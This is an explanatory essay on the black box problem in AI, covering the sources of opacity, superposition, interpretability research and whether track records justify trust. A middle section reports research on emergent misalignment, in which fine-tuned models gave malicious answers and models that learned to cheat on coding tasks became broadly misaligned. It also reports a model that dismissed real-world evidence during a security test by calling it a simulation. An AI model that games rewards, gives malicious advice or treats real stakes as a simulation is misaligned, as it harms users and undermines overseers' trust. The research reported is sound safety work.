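# The black box problem in AI: why understanding a system's internal processing matters for trust and accountability

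## What is the black box problem?

The black box problem is the difficulty of understanding, judging and answering for artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose internal steps people cannot follow. For example, a bank's software refuses a loan, or a hospital's software marks a scan as suspicious, and the person who reads the output cannot explain it. Often the engineers who built the software cannot explain it either. The philosopher Zednik (2019) writes in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that users are less willing to hand control to machines they do not understand, engineers struggle to repair them, and regulators cannot easily tell whether they treat people fairly. Writers disagree about how serious the problem is, and some hold that people can judge a system well enough from the outside.

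In engineering, a black box is any device that someone studies only through its inputs and outputs. A technician can test a sealed amplifier by feeding it a signal and measuring the result, without knowing the circuit. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) compares the AI case to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied stimulus and response but not the mind between them. The comparison fits only partly, because behaviourists chose not to look inside, whereas an engineer may record every number in an AI system and still be unable to explain it. Writers on the subject call a system "opaque" to a person when it is a black box to that person.

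### A rule and a network

Suppose a bank decides on loans by this rule:

1. Refuse if the applicant earns less than £20,000 a year.
2. Refuse if the applicant missed a debt payment in the last twelve months.
3. Otherwise, approve.

Anyone can check a decision against these lines. A refused applicant can find the line that led to her refusal and dispute either the fact it relied on (for example, the missed payment was the bank's error) or the rule itself.

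Now suppose the bank uses a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units. The application goes in as a list of numbers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a corresponding weight, adds up the products and one more adjustable number, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative results into zero. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before. With 1,000 inputs and two layers of 1,000 units, assessing one application takes about two million multiplications. The network then outputs a figure such as 0.794, which stands for a fairly high risk in Zednik's version of the example.

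Each multiplication is easier than the loan rule. Someone with the weights and enough years could redo the whole calculation on paper and arrive at 0.794, but no step would look like "income too low". An automatic training procedure, not a programmer, set the weights using records of earlier loans. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes such networks as fully transparent in a mathematical sense, yet not intelligible to people.

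Some AI systems fall between hand-written rules and neural networks. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hand-coded systems from "glass-box" systems, whose rules are derived from data but can be inspected by experts, and black-box systems, which are hard for experts to inspect. Its glass-box example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The tool uses logistic regression, in essence one weighted sum, so auditors can see which facts about a family raise the score. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, because a weighted sum with thousands of terms or a set of thousands of interacting hand-written rules can also be too complex for a person to follow.

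A rule that people can read can still be unfair. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a benefits rule that rejects anyone unemployed for more than six months, which may discriminate against women on maternity leave. But a reader can identify the line that causes the problem. The researchers contrast this with a hiring program that Amazon abandoned. Its developers had trained it on ten years of CVs, and it marked down applications that alluded to women's colleges or women's sports. No single rule in the program contained the bias, so anyone looking for it had to examine the outputs.

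### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), a starting point for many later writers, separates three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, the observer's lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between how machine learning computes and how people reason. These sources need different remedies, as the loan network shows.

The simplest source of opacity is secrecy. The bank may hide its program from competitors, or from applicants who would learn to game it. A court could remove this source of opacity by ordering the bank to publish the code and weights. Most applicants would still not understand the program, because they cannot read code. A programming course or a hired expert would help them.

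Even a specialist with the published weights, and so a complete description of the network, cannot explain why it refused a loan, because its processing does not match human reasoning. People assess a loan by considering income, debts and honesty in turn, whereas the network combines a thousand inputs at once, in proportions that nobody has named. Studying the weights further does not supply the missing concepts. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) quotes Ramón Alvarado and Paul Humphreys on opaque representations, which are internal stand-ins for things in the world whose features "do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts".

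The line between skill and mismatch is not always clear. Wood and Rebera (2026) observe in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that someone who can understand any part of a model may still fail to understand the whole, because it has too many parts. Developers may also retrain the model within weeks, before anyone finishes reviewing it. So education helps only up to a certain size of model.

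Public debate often confuses the sources of opacity. People who demand that companies "open up the algorithm" are objecting to secrecy, but disclosure alone does not make a network understandable. Disclosure is still useful, because outsiders with access can run the network on thousands of invented applicants and see who gets refused, which they cannot do with a secret one. The opposite confusion, which suits companies better, is to conclude that there is no point in releasing a network nobody understands.

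### Opaque to whom, and when

The most widely used definition of opacity predates the current wave of AI and comes from a paper on scientific simulations, Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). Under this definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t exactly when X does not know, at t, "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". "Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge. The idea also applies beyond neural networks. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), which follows it from simulation into machine learning, mentions climate models as partly opaque even to their developers.

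The definition makes opacity relative to a person and a time, so the same network can be opaque to the applicant and less so to the engineer. It is also strict, because not knowing one relevant element is enough to make a system opaque to someone. By that standard, nearly every machine is opaque to nearly everyone. Humphreys leaves room for partial opacity, but the definition's application depends mostly on what counts as "relevant". Zednik takes an element to be relevant if the person can cite it to explain another step or the final output. For a bank clerk, the relevant knowledge may be only the order in which to type a date of birth, while for an engineer it may be a pattern spread over half the network.

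*Grounds for trust* (2019), by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, ties the definition of opacity to justification. A process is opaque to X when X lacks access to the steps that justify its result and cannot survey them, that is, take them in as a whole. Distinguishing access from surveying is useful because someone can have access to the steps without being able to survey them, as with the specialist who has all the published loan weights but can survey almost none of what they contain.

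Humphreys adds a stronger notion, *essential* opacity, for cases where the nature of the agent X makes the knowledge impossible. Zednik takes this impossibility to be a practical matter of limited time, money and computing power, in which case better tools can reduce the opacity. Wood and Rebera speak of systems that are opaque "in principle" to any human, but one of their grounds is mathematics that people may not know *yet*. The time in Humphreys's definition therefore matters, because people could later learn that mathematics, and a finding that nobody understands a certain network applies to the time when it was made.

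Müller classifies opacity by who lacks the relevant knowledge. Under *shallow* opacity, the affected person does not know how the system reached its output, but the institution that runs it could find out. A bank that tells a customer "the system has decided" may just not have checked why. Under *standard* opacity, which includes Burrell's mismatch, the experts do not know either. Müller's own addition is *deep* opacity, which covers what nobody could know even under ideal conditions. His example is a supposedly anonymous dataset. No expert can state everything that people will learn from it by applying new methods or combining it with other data, which matters greatly for privacy. For a refused loan or a mistaken attack, the important distinction is between shallow and standard opacity, because an institution under shallow opacity could find an explanation and has no excuse for not giving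 one.

If a system's opacity depends on who is trying to understand it, so does the remedy. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) identified the roles people play in relation to a machine learning system and applied them to several scenarios, including a loan application and a military operation to kill or capture a target. The table adapts their scheme.

| Role | Loan application | Military operation | What this person needs to know |
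|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | The lender's or a contractor's developers | Staff of the armed forces and their contractors | What inside the system produces its errors, and how to change it |
| Operator | The clerk who deals with the applicant | The analyst who queries the system | Which inputs are right, and what the outputs stand for |
| User, who decides on the basis of the output | Senior lending staff | The mission commander | What an output means for this decision, and how far to rely on it |
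| Affected person | The applicant | The target, or someone mistaken for the target | Why the decision went this way, and how to contest or change it |
| Investigator | A financial regulator or ombudsman | Members of a tribunal | Whether past outputs, and the decisions that rested on them, were lawful |

Tomsett and colleagues also include the people whose data went into training, who may not know they have a role. The interests in the table conflict. An applicant who knows exactly how the risk score works may game it, and an enemy who knows how a recognition system works may hide from it, so one person may have grounds to withhold an explanation that another is owed.

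### Three different questions

People who say they do not understand a system may mean its general behaviour, its mechanism, or one particular output. Explaining one of these often does not explain the others.

General behaviour is the easiest to study from outside, without examining the network's weights. The bank can run its network on ten thousand old applications, count how often a low risk score went with a repaid loan, and compare the scores of men and women. But the results depend on the quality of the sample and provide little evidence about applicants unlike those in it.

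A system's mechanism is what happens between its input and its output, and two systems can behave alike but have different mechanisms. Zednik discusses an example from Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues (2018), who studied networks that work out nested sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), reading from left to right. A network could finish each bracket as it closes, or it could drop the brackets and keep a running total, flipping plus and minus signs where necessary. Both methods give −1, so correct final answers can't show which one a network uses. But just after the 3, the bracket method has an intermediate result of −1, while the running total is 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained a second network to read such intermediate values off the internal activity of the first, and the readings fitted the running total better.

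A system's mechanism can be understood at more than one level. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) borrows the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between algorithmic transparency (knowing the high-level rules a system follows) and structural transparency (knowing how its weights carry out those rules), and concludes that deep learning models lack both.

Another question is why a particular applicant received a score of 0.794. A good record over ten thousand applications does not explain her score, and neither would a full account of the mechanism, unless somebody traced her application through it. A partial explanation may not require any account of the mechanism. If the bank reruns her application with a higher income and the score drops below the threshold for refusal, she learns that the higher income would have been enough to bring her score below that threshold.

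The word "why" is also ambiguous. Müller points out that someone who asks why a bank refused her usually wants both a cause and a justification, meaning reasons that would make the refusal right. A printout of two million multiplications gives the full cause but no reasons. Zednik uses "why" to ask which regularity in the world a system's behaviour tracks. He illustrates this with an old and, he says, probably apocryphal story about a network trained to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. It did well on the photographs, but the friendly tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the enemy ones under cloud, and the network had learned to distinguish the weather. The headquarters staff who must decide whether to fire would want to know that, and could find out by comparing the photographs with the classifications, without tracing any calculations.

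### Trustworthiness, reliance and accountability

A system is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whether or not people trust it. Reliance is acting on a system's output, with or without good reason. A clerk who passes on the risk score because her manager told her to is relying on the network, whatever she thinks of it.

Evidence about a system's general behaviour is the most direct evidence of whether it is trustworthy, at least under tested conditions. Understanding its mechanism matters more as conditions change. For example, someone who knows that the tank network responds to clouds can predict how it will fail on a sunny battlefield. Philosophers disagree about whether a good record is enough to justify trust. Reliance is often about a single case, because the user has to decide whether to act on the output in front of them.

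Accountability is a relation between people in which someone must explain and justify conduct to others, who can judge it and impose consequences. For public bodies, Rystrøm and colleagues say it must be possible to attribute a public action to a responsible actor who can answer for it. An explanation of one output is therefore only part of the evidence, which also includes who chose the system, who tested it, and what they knew. Similarly, Müller sees the aim of explainable AI as helping the people who use a system explain the decisions they based on it, and he does not expect the machine to account for itself.

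The black box problem gets harder when no human decision comes between a system's output and the harm it causes. Wood and Rebera imagine a security service whose opaque recognition software flags an unarmed man as a threat. A guard checks the video and sees no weapon, so the error causes no harm. They then imagine the same software in an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. The users cannot restrict the weapon to situations where the software is reliable, because they do not know what mistakes it will make or what would trigger them. If the weapon is out of radio range, nobody can call off the attack. If nobody could have foreseen the mistake, there may be no one who can fairly be blamed, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

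## Why can the programmers not explain what they built?

Programmers write the procedure that sets a neural network's weights, but they do not set the weights themselves. They can therefore understand every line of their own code and still not know why the finished network refused a loan.

### What programmers write

Before training starts, programmers choose the network's architecture, which is how many layers and units it has and how the units connect. They also choose a training objective, a formula that measures how wrong an output is, and build a data pipeline that collects the training examples, cleans them and feeds them to the network. For a language model such as those behind ChatGPT, the first objective is to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of example answers. They also use reinforcement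 learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a scoring program rewards some more highly than others.

The code for the basic procedure can be very short. In *microgpt*, the AI researcher Karpathy presents a complete program for training and running a small language model in 200 lines of Python, and writes that "everything else is just efficiency". This slightly overstates the point, since commercial models also go through the further training described above. His program learns from a list of names and then invents new ones, though no line of the code states which letters tend to follow which. Trained on a list of towns instead, the same 200 lines would produce a model that invents town names.

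OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that staff at the company, which makes ChatGPT, design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that result. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, calls AI "grown more than designed". Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also speaks of "growing" a model in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The comparison to growing understates developers' control, because they pick the data and the objective and can repeat a training run with either one changed, but it is accurate for the weights, which nobody chooses individually.

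### One training step by hand

The smallest possible network has one weight, *w*, and multiplies its input by it. Suppose *w* starts at 0.5, and the only training example has an input of 2 and a target of 3.

1. The network predicts 0.5 × 2 = 1.
2. The squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4.
3. The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as *w* changes. For a squared error it equals 2 × (prediction − target) × input, which here is 2 × (−2) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means that a larger *w* would give a smaller error.
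4. The procedure multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate (here 0.1), and subtracts the result from the weight: 0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3.

The prediction has moved from 1 to 2.6, and the squared error has dropped from 4 to 0.16. A second step gives a weight of 1.46 and a prediction of 2.92. Further steps of this method, called gradient descent, bring the weight closer to 1.5.

So far anyone could explain why the weight approaches 1.5, because 3 divided by 2 is 1.5. A second example, with an input of 1 and a target of 1, makes the weight harder to explain because no weight fits both examples exactly. If the procedure uses this example when *w* is 1.3, it lowers the weight to 1.24, and the prediction for the first example gets worse, from 2.6 to 2.48. The weight with the smallest total squared error is 1.4, which makes both predictions slightly wrong. Someone who saw only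 the number 1.4 could not work out which two examples had produced it.

A second weight makes the network harder to explain. If the network multiplies its input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂, the values 1 and 1.5 give the same outputs as 0.5 and 3. A reader therefore can't interpret *w*₁ without also knowing *w*₂. The weights also interact during training, because the gradient for *w*₁ includes *w*₂ as a factor.

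In a large language model, billions of weights depend on one another in this way. The training procedure computes a gradient for every weight, usually averaged over a batch of examples, adjusts all the weights at once, and repeats this with the next batch. Each adjustment is about as simple as the step from 0.5 to 1.3. Nobody decides what a particular unit will stand for or records why a weight went up.

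The developers also cannot calculate in advance how the trained model will behave. Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. He adds that the field has no satisfactory theory of generalisation, which is how a model behaves on inputs unlike those in its training.

### Why the weights do not explain the outputs

A company has every weight of its model on disk but no list of what the weights do. OpenAI points out that each unit in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and that most units seem to perform many distinct functions. A concept such as "missed a payment" may be spread over hundreds of units, each of which also helps represent other things.

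*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, another AI company, examines one cause of this overlap in networks small enough to understand fully. It uses "feature" to mean a property of the input that a network represents, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. The researchers trained a tiny network to compress five features of varying importance into two units and then recover them. The two units' outputs can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, and each feature corresponds to a direction on that sheet. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

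Researchers call it superposition when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. This has a drawback, which a regular pentagon can illustrate. Suppose features A to E lie in order, 72 degrees apart, and the next layer reads each feature by measuring how far the point lies in that feature's direction.

| Feature | Reading when only A is present | Reading when A and C are present |
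|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.50 |

The next layer can clean up the first column by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. This leaves A at 0.69, which is too low, and the others at zero. In the second column, the same steps remove A and C, which are present, and leave B, which is absent. So the arrangement works well only when features rarely occur together.

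The network is hard to interpret one unit at a time because several features contribute to each unit's value. Larger layers allow far more overlap. A layer of *n* units has at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this carried over to real networks. Later work has kept the basic idea but added complications. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some features with a recognisable meaning have a more complicated shape than a single direction, so even a complete list of directions would leave something out. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that for features to remain readable by one fixed linear calculation, whatever combination is active, a layer's width must grow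 almost with the square of the number active at once. It also cites a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit, who showed that for certain families of logical tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them.

Developers can train a network to be less tangled. OpenAI forced most of the weights in some small language models to zero, so that each unit had only a few dozen connections. In one model, researchers found a small circuit that closes quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit still worked when they removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. This circuit is close to a readable rule, but sparser weights make a model less capable, according to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the paper on this work. The paper also reports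 that keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge. For ordinary models, researchers have to separate the features after training, with methods that so far give partial answers.

### A behaviour nobody trained for

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that Jan Betley and colleagues discovered what they called emergent misalignment by accident in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training answers were secure or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational, so flawed code alone was not enough to cause it.

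Other researchers have since measured the effect, with uneven results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found that misaligned behaviour rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and by 13.4 points on a general alignment test. The effect was much weaker in Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that 2.1% or 4.8% of the model's answers were misaligned, depending on the prompt format, compared with about zero after training on secure code. Another team found none in Qwen3-32B. But *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment scores fell in all four model families it tested, including much larger Qwen models. The effect is real, but a developer could not predict how strong it would be in a new model.

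Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found part of the explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first showed that the problem was not limited to code. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and every copy became broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning had the same effect on another model, even though it only scores the model's answers and provides no examples of bad ones.

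The researchers then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the activity down into 2.1 million components. They picked out the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on a set of 44 test questions, and added each one to the original GPT-4o's activity to see whether its answers changed. Of the ten components with the strongest effect, the most powerful was one they named the "toxic persona", which responded in ordinary text mainly to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the component directly and the model's behaviour changed as a result.

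The researchers think GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains, from the text it was first trained on. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give someone insecure code, so strengthening the villain was one way for training to reduce the error on the 6,000 examples. But a villain also behaves badly outside of code. The damage was easy to undo, as 35 more training steps on secure code, with four examples in each, reduced misalignment to 0.1%.

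Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case in several ways. They already knew which behaviour they were looking for, could produce it at will, and compared the model before and after brief training on narrow data. They also say they understand little about how the ten components combine to produce particular answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* is more sceptical of explanations based on interpretability tools, which it considers too narrow and too dependent on subjective definitions. It questions whether the spread of bad behaviour is surprising, given how the original model already represents the training data.

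### What disclosure can tell outsiders

The insecure-code experiment shows how little source code can reveal. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* used the same training recipe for the secure and insecure versions within each model family. An investigator who had only the training code could not tell which version turned malicious. The versions differed in their training examples, and even someone who had read all 6,000 would probably have predicted only that the model would write bad code.

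Outsiders learn more from weights, which let them test the model, and more still from the training data and copies of the model saved during training. OLMo 2, a family of language models, comes with such copies. Goodfire, an interpretability company, compared them and found an unintended harmful behaviour that had appeared during a stage that trains the model to prefer some answers over others. Goodfire's account is based on *In-the-Wild Model Organisms* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), which traces such changes to the training examples responsible. The method ranked the examples by how suspect they were. The researchers then removed the top 30,000, or swapped which answer counted as the preferred one, and repeated that stage of training, which they could not have done with only the finished weights.

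Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks during its own reinforcement learning became misaligned more broadly. Researchers who wanted to check this had neither the weights nor the details of the training, so *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* set out to reproduce the finding with other models. They could test whether something similar happens elsewhere, but could not examine the original case. Source code is likely to be the least informative part of whatever the law obliges a company to hand over.

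### What programmers can explain without reading the weights

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists the things that shape a language model's behaviour: its data, its training goal, its architecture, the system around it and the context of the conversation. Developers can examine all of these without interpreting the model's weights, and doing so is sometimes enough to explain a strange behaviour.

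OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. A few months later, OpenAI noticed that the word was most common in answers to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. This setting accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The company then compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the training score meant to encourage a nerdy style was higher for answers with those words.

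That did not explain why goblins also turned up for users who had never chosen the Nerdy setting. OpenAI tracked the word during training and found that it spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions at nearly the same relative rate. The company had also reused some of the model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning. When staff searched those examples, they found many goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI used usage figures, reward scores and training data to establish where the habit came from, but this did not show how the weights produce it.

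Accidental patterns in training data can have similar effects. For instance, if the coding examples use unusually formal language, a model may learn to treat formal language as a request for code. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports unintended behaviours of this kind in models from several leading companies. It introduces one tool that finds them from the outside and another that traces them to particular training data.

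A search of this kind can also fail. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on why its model Claude Mythos 5 had explained away evidence that it was acting on the real internet during a security test. The model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its chain of thought, the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. Anthropic looked for the source of this "biased reasoning" in the model's training. The share of training episodes in which a classifier flagged milder versions fell from 3.4% early in reinforcement learning to 2.0% late in it, so the rewards did not seem to be encouraging the habit. Anthropic found no definitive root cause.

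Anthropic could still measure the behaviour and reduce it. It wrote twelve test scenarios and scored the model's reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The released model averaged about 4.1. A version trained on more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as stopping when a task is impossible, averaged about 2.8. A developer can learn from tests like these how a model behaves in those scenarios and whether a change in training helped, even when nobody knows where the behaviour came from.

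The instructions a developer gives a model at run time are the easiest part to explain, because people write them in ordinary language. OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the source of the goblins, so it added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to keep them out. The instruction did not change the weights, and OpenAI published a command that removes it for users who want the goblins.

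## Is a good track record enough for trust?

People can count how often a network's outputs turn out to be right even if they can't read its weights. Some philosophers hold that such outside evidence can justify believing an opaque system's outputs. Their case is strongest in medicine, where doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

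Doctors prescribed aspirin to relieve pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors judged both drugs by their effects on patients.

Good explanations, on the other hand, have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons treating breast cancer used to remove as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because more people were developing cancer and dying in this group than in the comparison group.

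Defenders of black-box systems conclude that careful testing matters more than explanation when causes are poorly understood. If a hospital picks an interpretable program that misses more tumours than an opaque one, that choice harms the patients whose tumours the opaque one would have caught. But the defenders want more than a good score. They want hospitals to treat the program like a licensed drug, using it only for the task it was tested on, comparing it with current practice, and checking it again as conditions change.

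The comparison with drugs is imperfect. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. They add that how an algorithm works depends on people, whereas how aspirin works is a fact of nature. A software developer can often choose a more readable design, or at least stop the program from changing after the tests, so ignorance of the mechanism is a weaker excuse for software than for aspirin.

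### Justified belief without understanding

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek give the argument a general form, which they call computational reliabilism. They build on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup is a better sign that the next one will be good if it came from a reliable machine than if an unreliable machine made it by luck. Durán and Formanek apply this reasoning to computer simulations. Nobody can check every step of a large computation, so if justification required that, scientists would rarely be justified in believing the results of their simulations.

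The theory requires more than counting successes. Durán and Formanek list four sources of reliability:

1. Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical problem it was written for, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
2. Robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models agree. One research team simulated an epidemic in Italy with a model of individual people and again with a model of whole populations connected by travel. Agreement between two such models is unlikely to come from a quirk of either.
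3. A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
4. Expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Durán and Formanek also want scientists to have reasons for trusting the checks themselves, which Goldman did not require. For example, if a simulation depends on a random-number generator whose numbers are not really random, its results are worthless however well the rest of the code works. The generator therefore needs to be checked, and so does the method of checking it. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

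*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies the theory to medicine and uses a similar regress argument against explanations. Suppose a second program draws a coloured map over a photograph of a mole to show what a cancer detector responded to. The doctor must now trust the second program, which may be just as opaque as the first. This is a good objection to explanations from separate opaque programs, but it doesn't apply to a model simple enough to read directly, such as a three-line loan rule. Véliz and colleagues also noticed that the article seems to contradict itself, since elsewhere it calls transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

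*Beyond transparency* (2025) restates the theory to require that a reliable algorithm produce true outputs most of the time and that people have specified, coded and maintained it using a range of such outside checks. It argues that transparency would support belief in the outputs of an algorithm that labels suspects as criminals or non-criminals, while under computational reliabilism the algorithm would count as unreliable. Outside evidence can therefore count against a system as well as for it.

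But "most of the time" is a low standard. A program that calculates chemotherapy doses correctly 95% of the time gives one patient in twenty the wrong dose. Durán and Jongsma also accept that a justified belief does not settle what to do. In their example, an algorithm predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Two doctors believe the prediction and prioritize safety, but one gives antibiotics immediately while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

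A track record also depends on being able to find out which outputs were right. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* argues that astronomers should trust opaque methods only where other methods provide independent checks. A bank can see whether the people it lends to repay, but it can't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The network's record can therefore look excellent even if it wrongly turns away thousands of people.

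### Trusting a system to do what?

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) argues that trust in AI always concerns a particular "contract", meaning an expectation such as "this system will not discriminate by race". A person trusts the system if they believe it will keep to the contract and accept the risk that it won't. The system is trustworthy if it can keep to the contract, so it may be trustworthy for one contract and not for another.

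Users need to be able to tell when a model is right and when it is wrong, and an overall score does not help with that. Suppose two models each answer half of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. The first guesses at random, while the second is usually right about one group of people and usually wrong about another. Their scores are equally bad, but someone who knows the pattern can rely on the second model for the group it usually gets right.

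Jacovi and Miller also propose a test of whether trust is warranted, in which a researcher makes the model worse without telling the user and measures whether the user's trust falls. If a clerk trusts a risk score because the screen looks professional, his trust will stay the same, which shows that it never depended on the model's quality.

On this account, a user can gain warranted trust in a system by understanding its reasoning and finding it sound, or from its behaviour. Trust based on behaviour is in effect trust in the evaluation. The test cases must resemble the ones the user will face, the marking answers must be correct, and the score must measure what was promised in the contract. A good record can meet these conditions, but a user who sees only the final percentage cannot tell whether it does.

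In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, Von Eschenbach (2021) takes the stricter view that trust requires transparency. But he doubts that current techniques can make deep networks much less opaque to most people. He therefore recommends making the wider system of people and technology around the AI more trustworthy, so that people can trust the AI because they trust that system. In practice, this is close to the reliabilists' advice, since they also look for evidence outside the algorithm.

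In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) argues that trust does not need transparency and compares opaque military systems to dogs. Dog owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would because they are familiar with them, even though the psychologist knows more about why dogs behave as they do. Wood wants soldiers to gain the same familiarity with AI systems by acting as "handlers". They would take part in a system's training, see the data and the mistakes, and try to trick or break it. They would then go with it into the field and help repair it afterwards. Someone who has watched a system fail in fog, for instance, would know to restrict its use in those conditions.

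This would give handlers a sense of when the system goes wrong, which a percentage does not. Wood also shows how a track record can measure the wrong thing. A weapon might find and hit enemy vehicles every time but take no account of the civilians standing next to them, and a tally of hits would make it look perfect.

Wood acknowledges several differences between dogs and machines. A dog's mistake is usually confined to one situation, whereas a fault in shared software can appear in every vehicle that runs it. Soldiers may also grow too attached to a machine, like the bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. A handler's feel for a system comes from limited experience with one version of it, and retraining may change the system's behavior overnight, which doesn't happen to dogs. Wood offers the approach as a sketch, and experiments would need to show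 that handlers predict failures better than ordinary operators do.

### How much a clean record rules out

Even a perfect test record leaves room for a surprising number of failures. Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing each time, and one trial doesn't affect another. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians commonly look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

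(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in 20,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 600 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 6 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1 |

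The true failure rate may be far lower than the bound, but someone who has seen only 1,000 trials without a failure cannot rule out a rate of 0.3%, or 60 failures in 20,000 uses. A single failure in those trials would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

The calculation also depends on the trials being independent. If testers film ten street scenes and show the system a hundred nearly identical frames from each, they run 1,000 trials but get little more evidence than ten independent trials would give. With ten trials and no failures, the bound is 26%.

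The bound also applies only if real use resembles the test. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, and when a scan is unclear, the algorithm correctly treats their postcode as a sign of serious disease. If the factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may still treat the postcode that way, and some of those patients may have surgery they don't need. The mistake is hard to notice because a surgeon who removes a harmless tumour never finds this out. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment.

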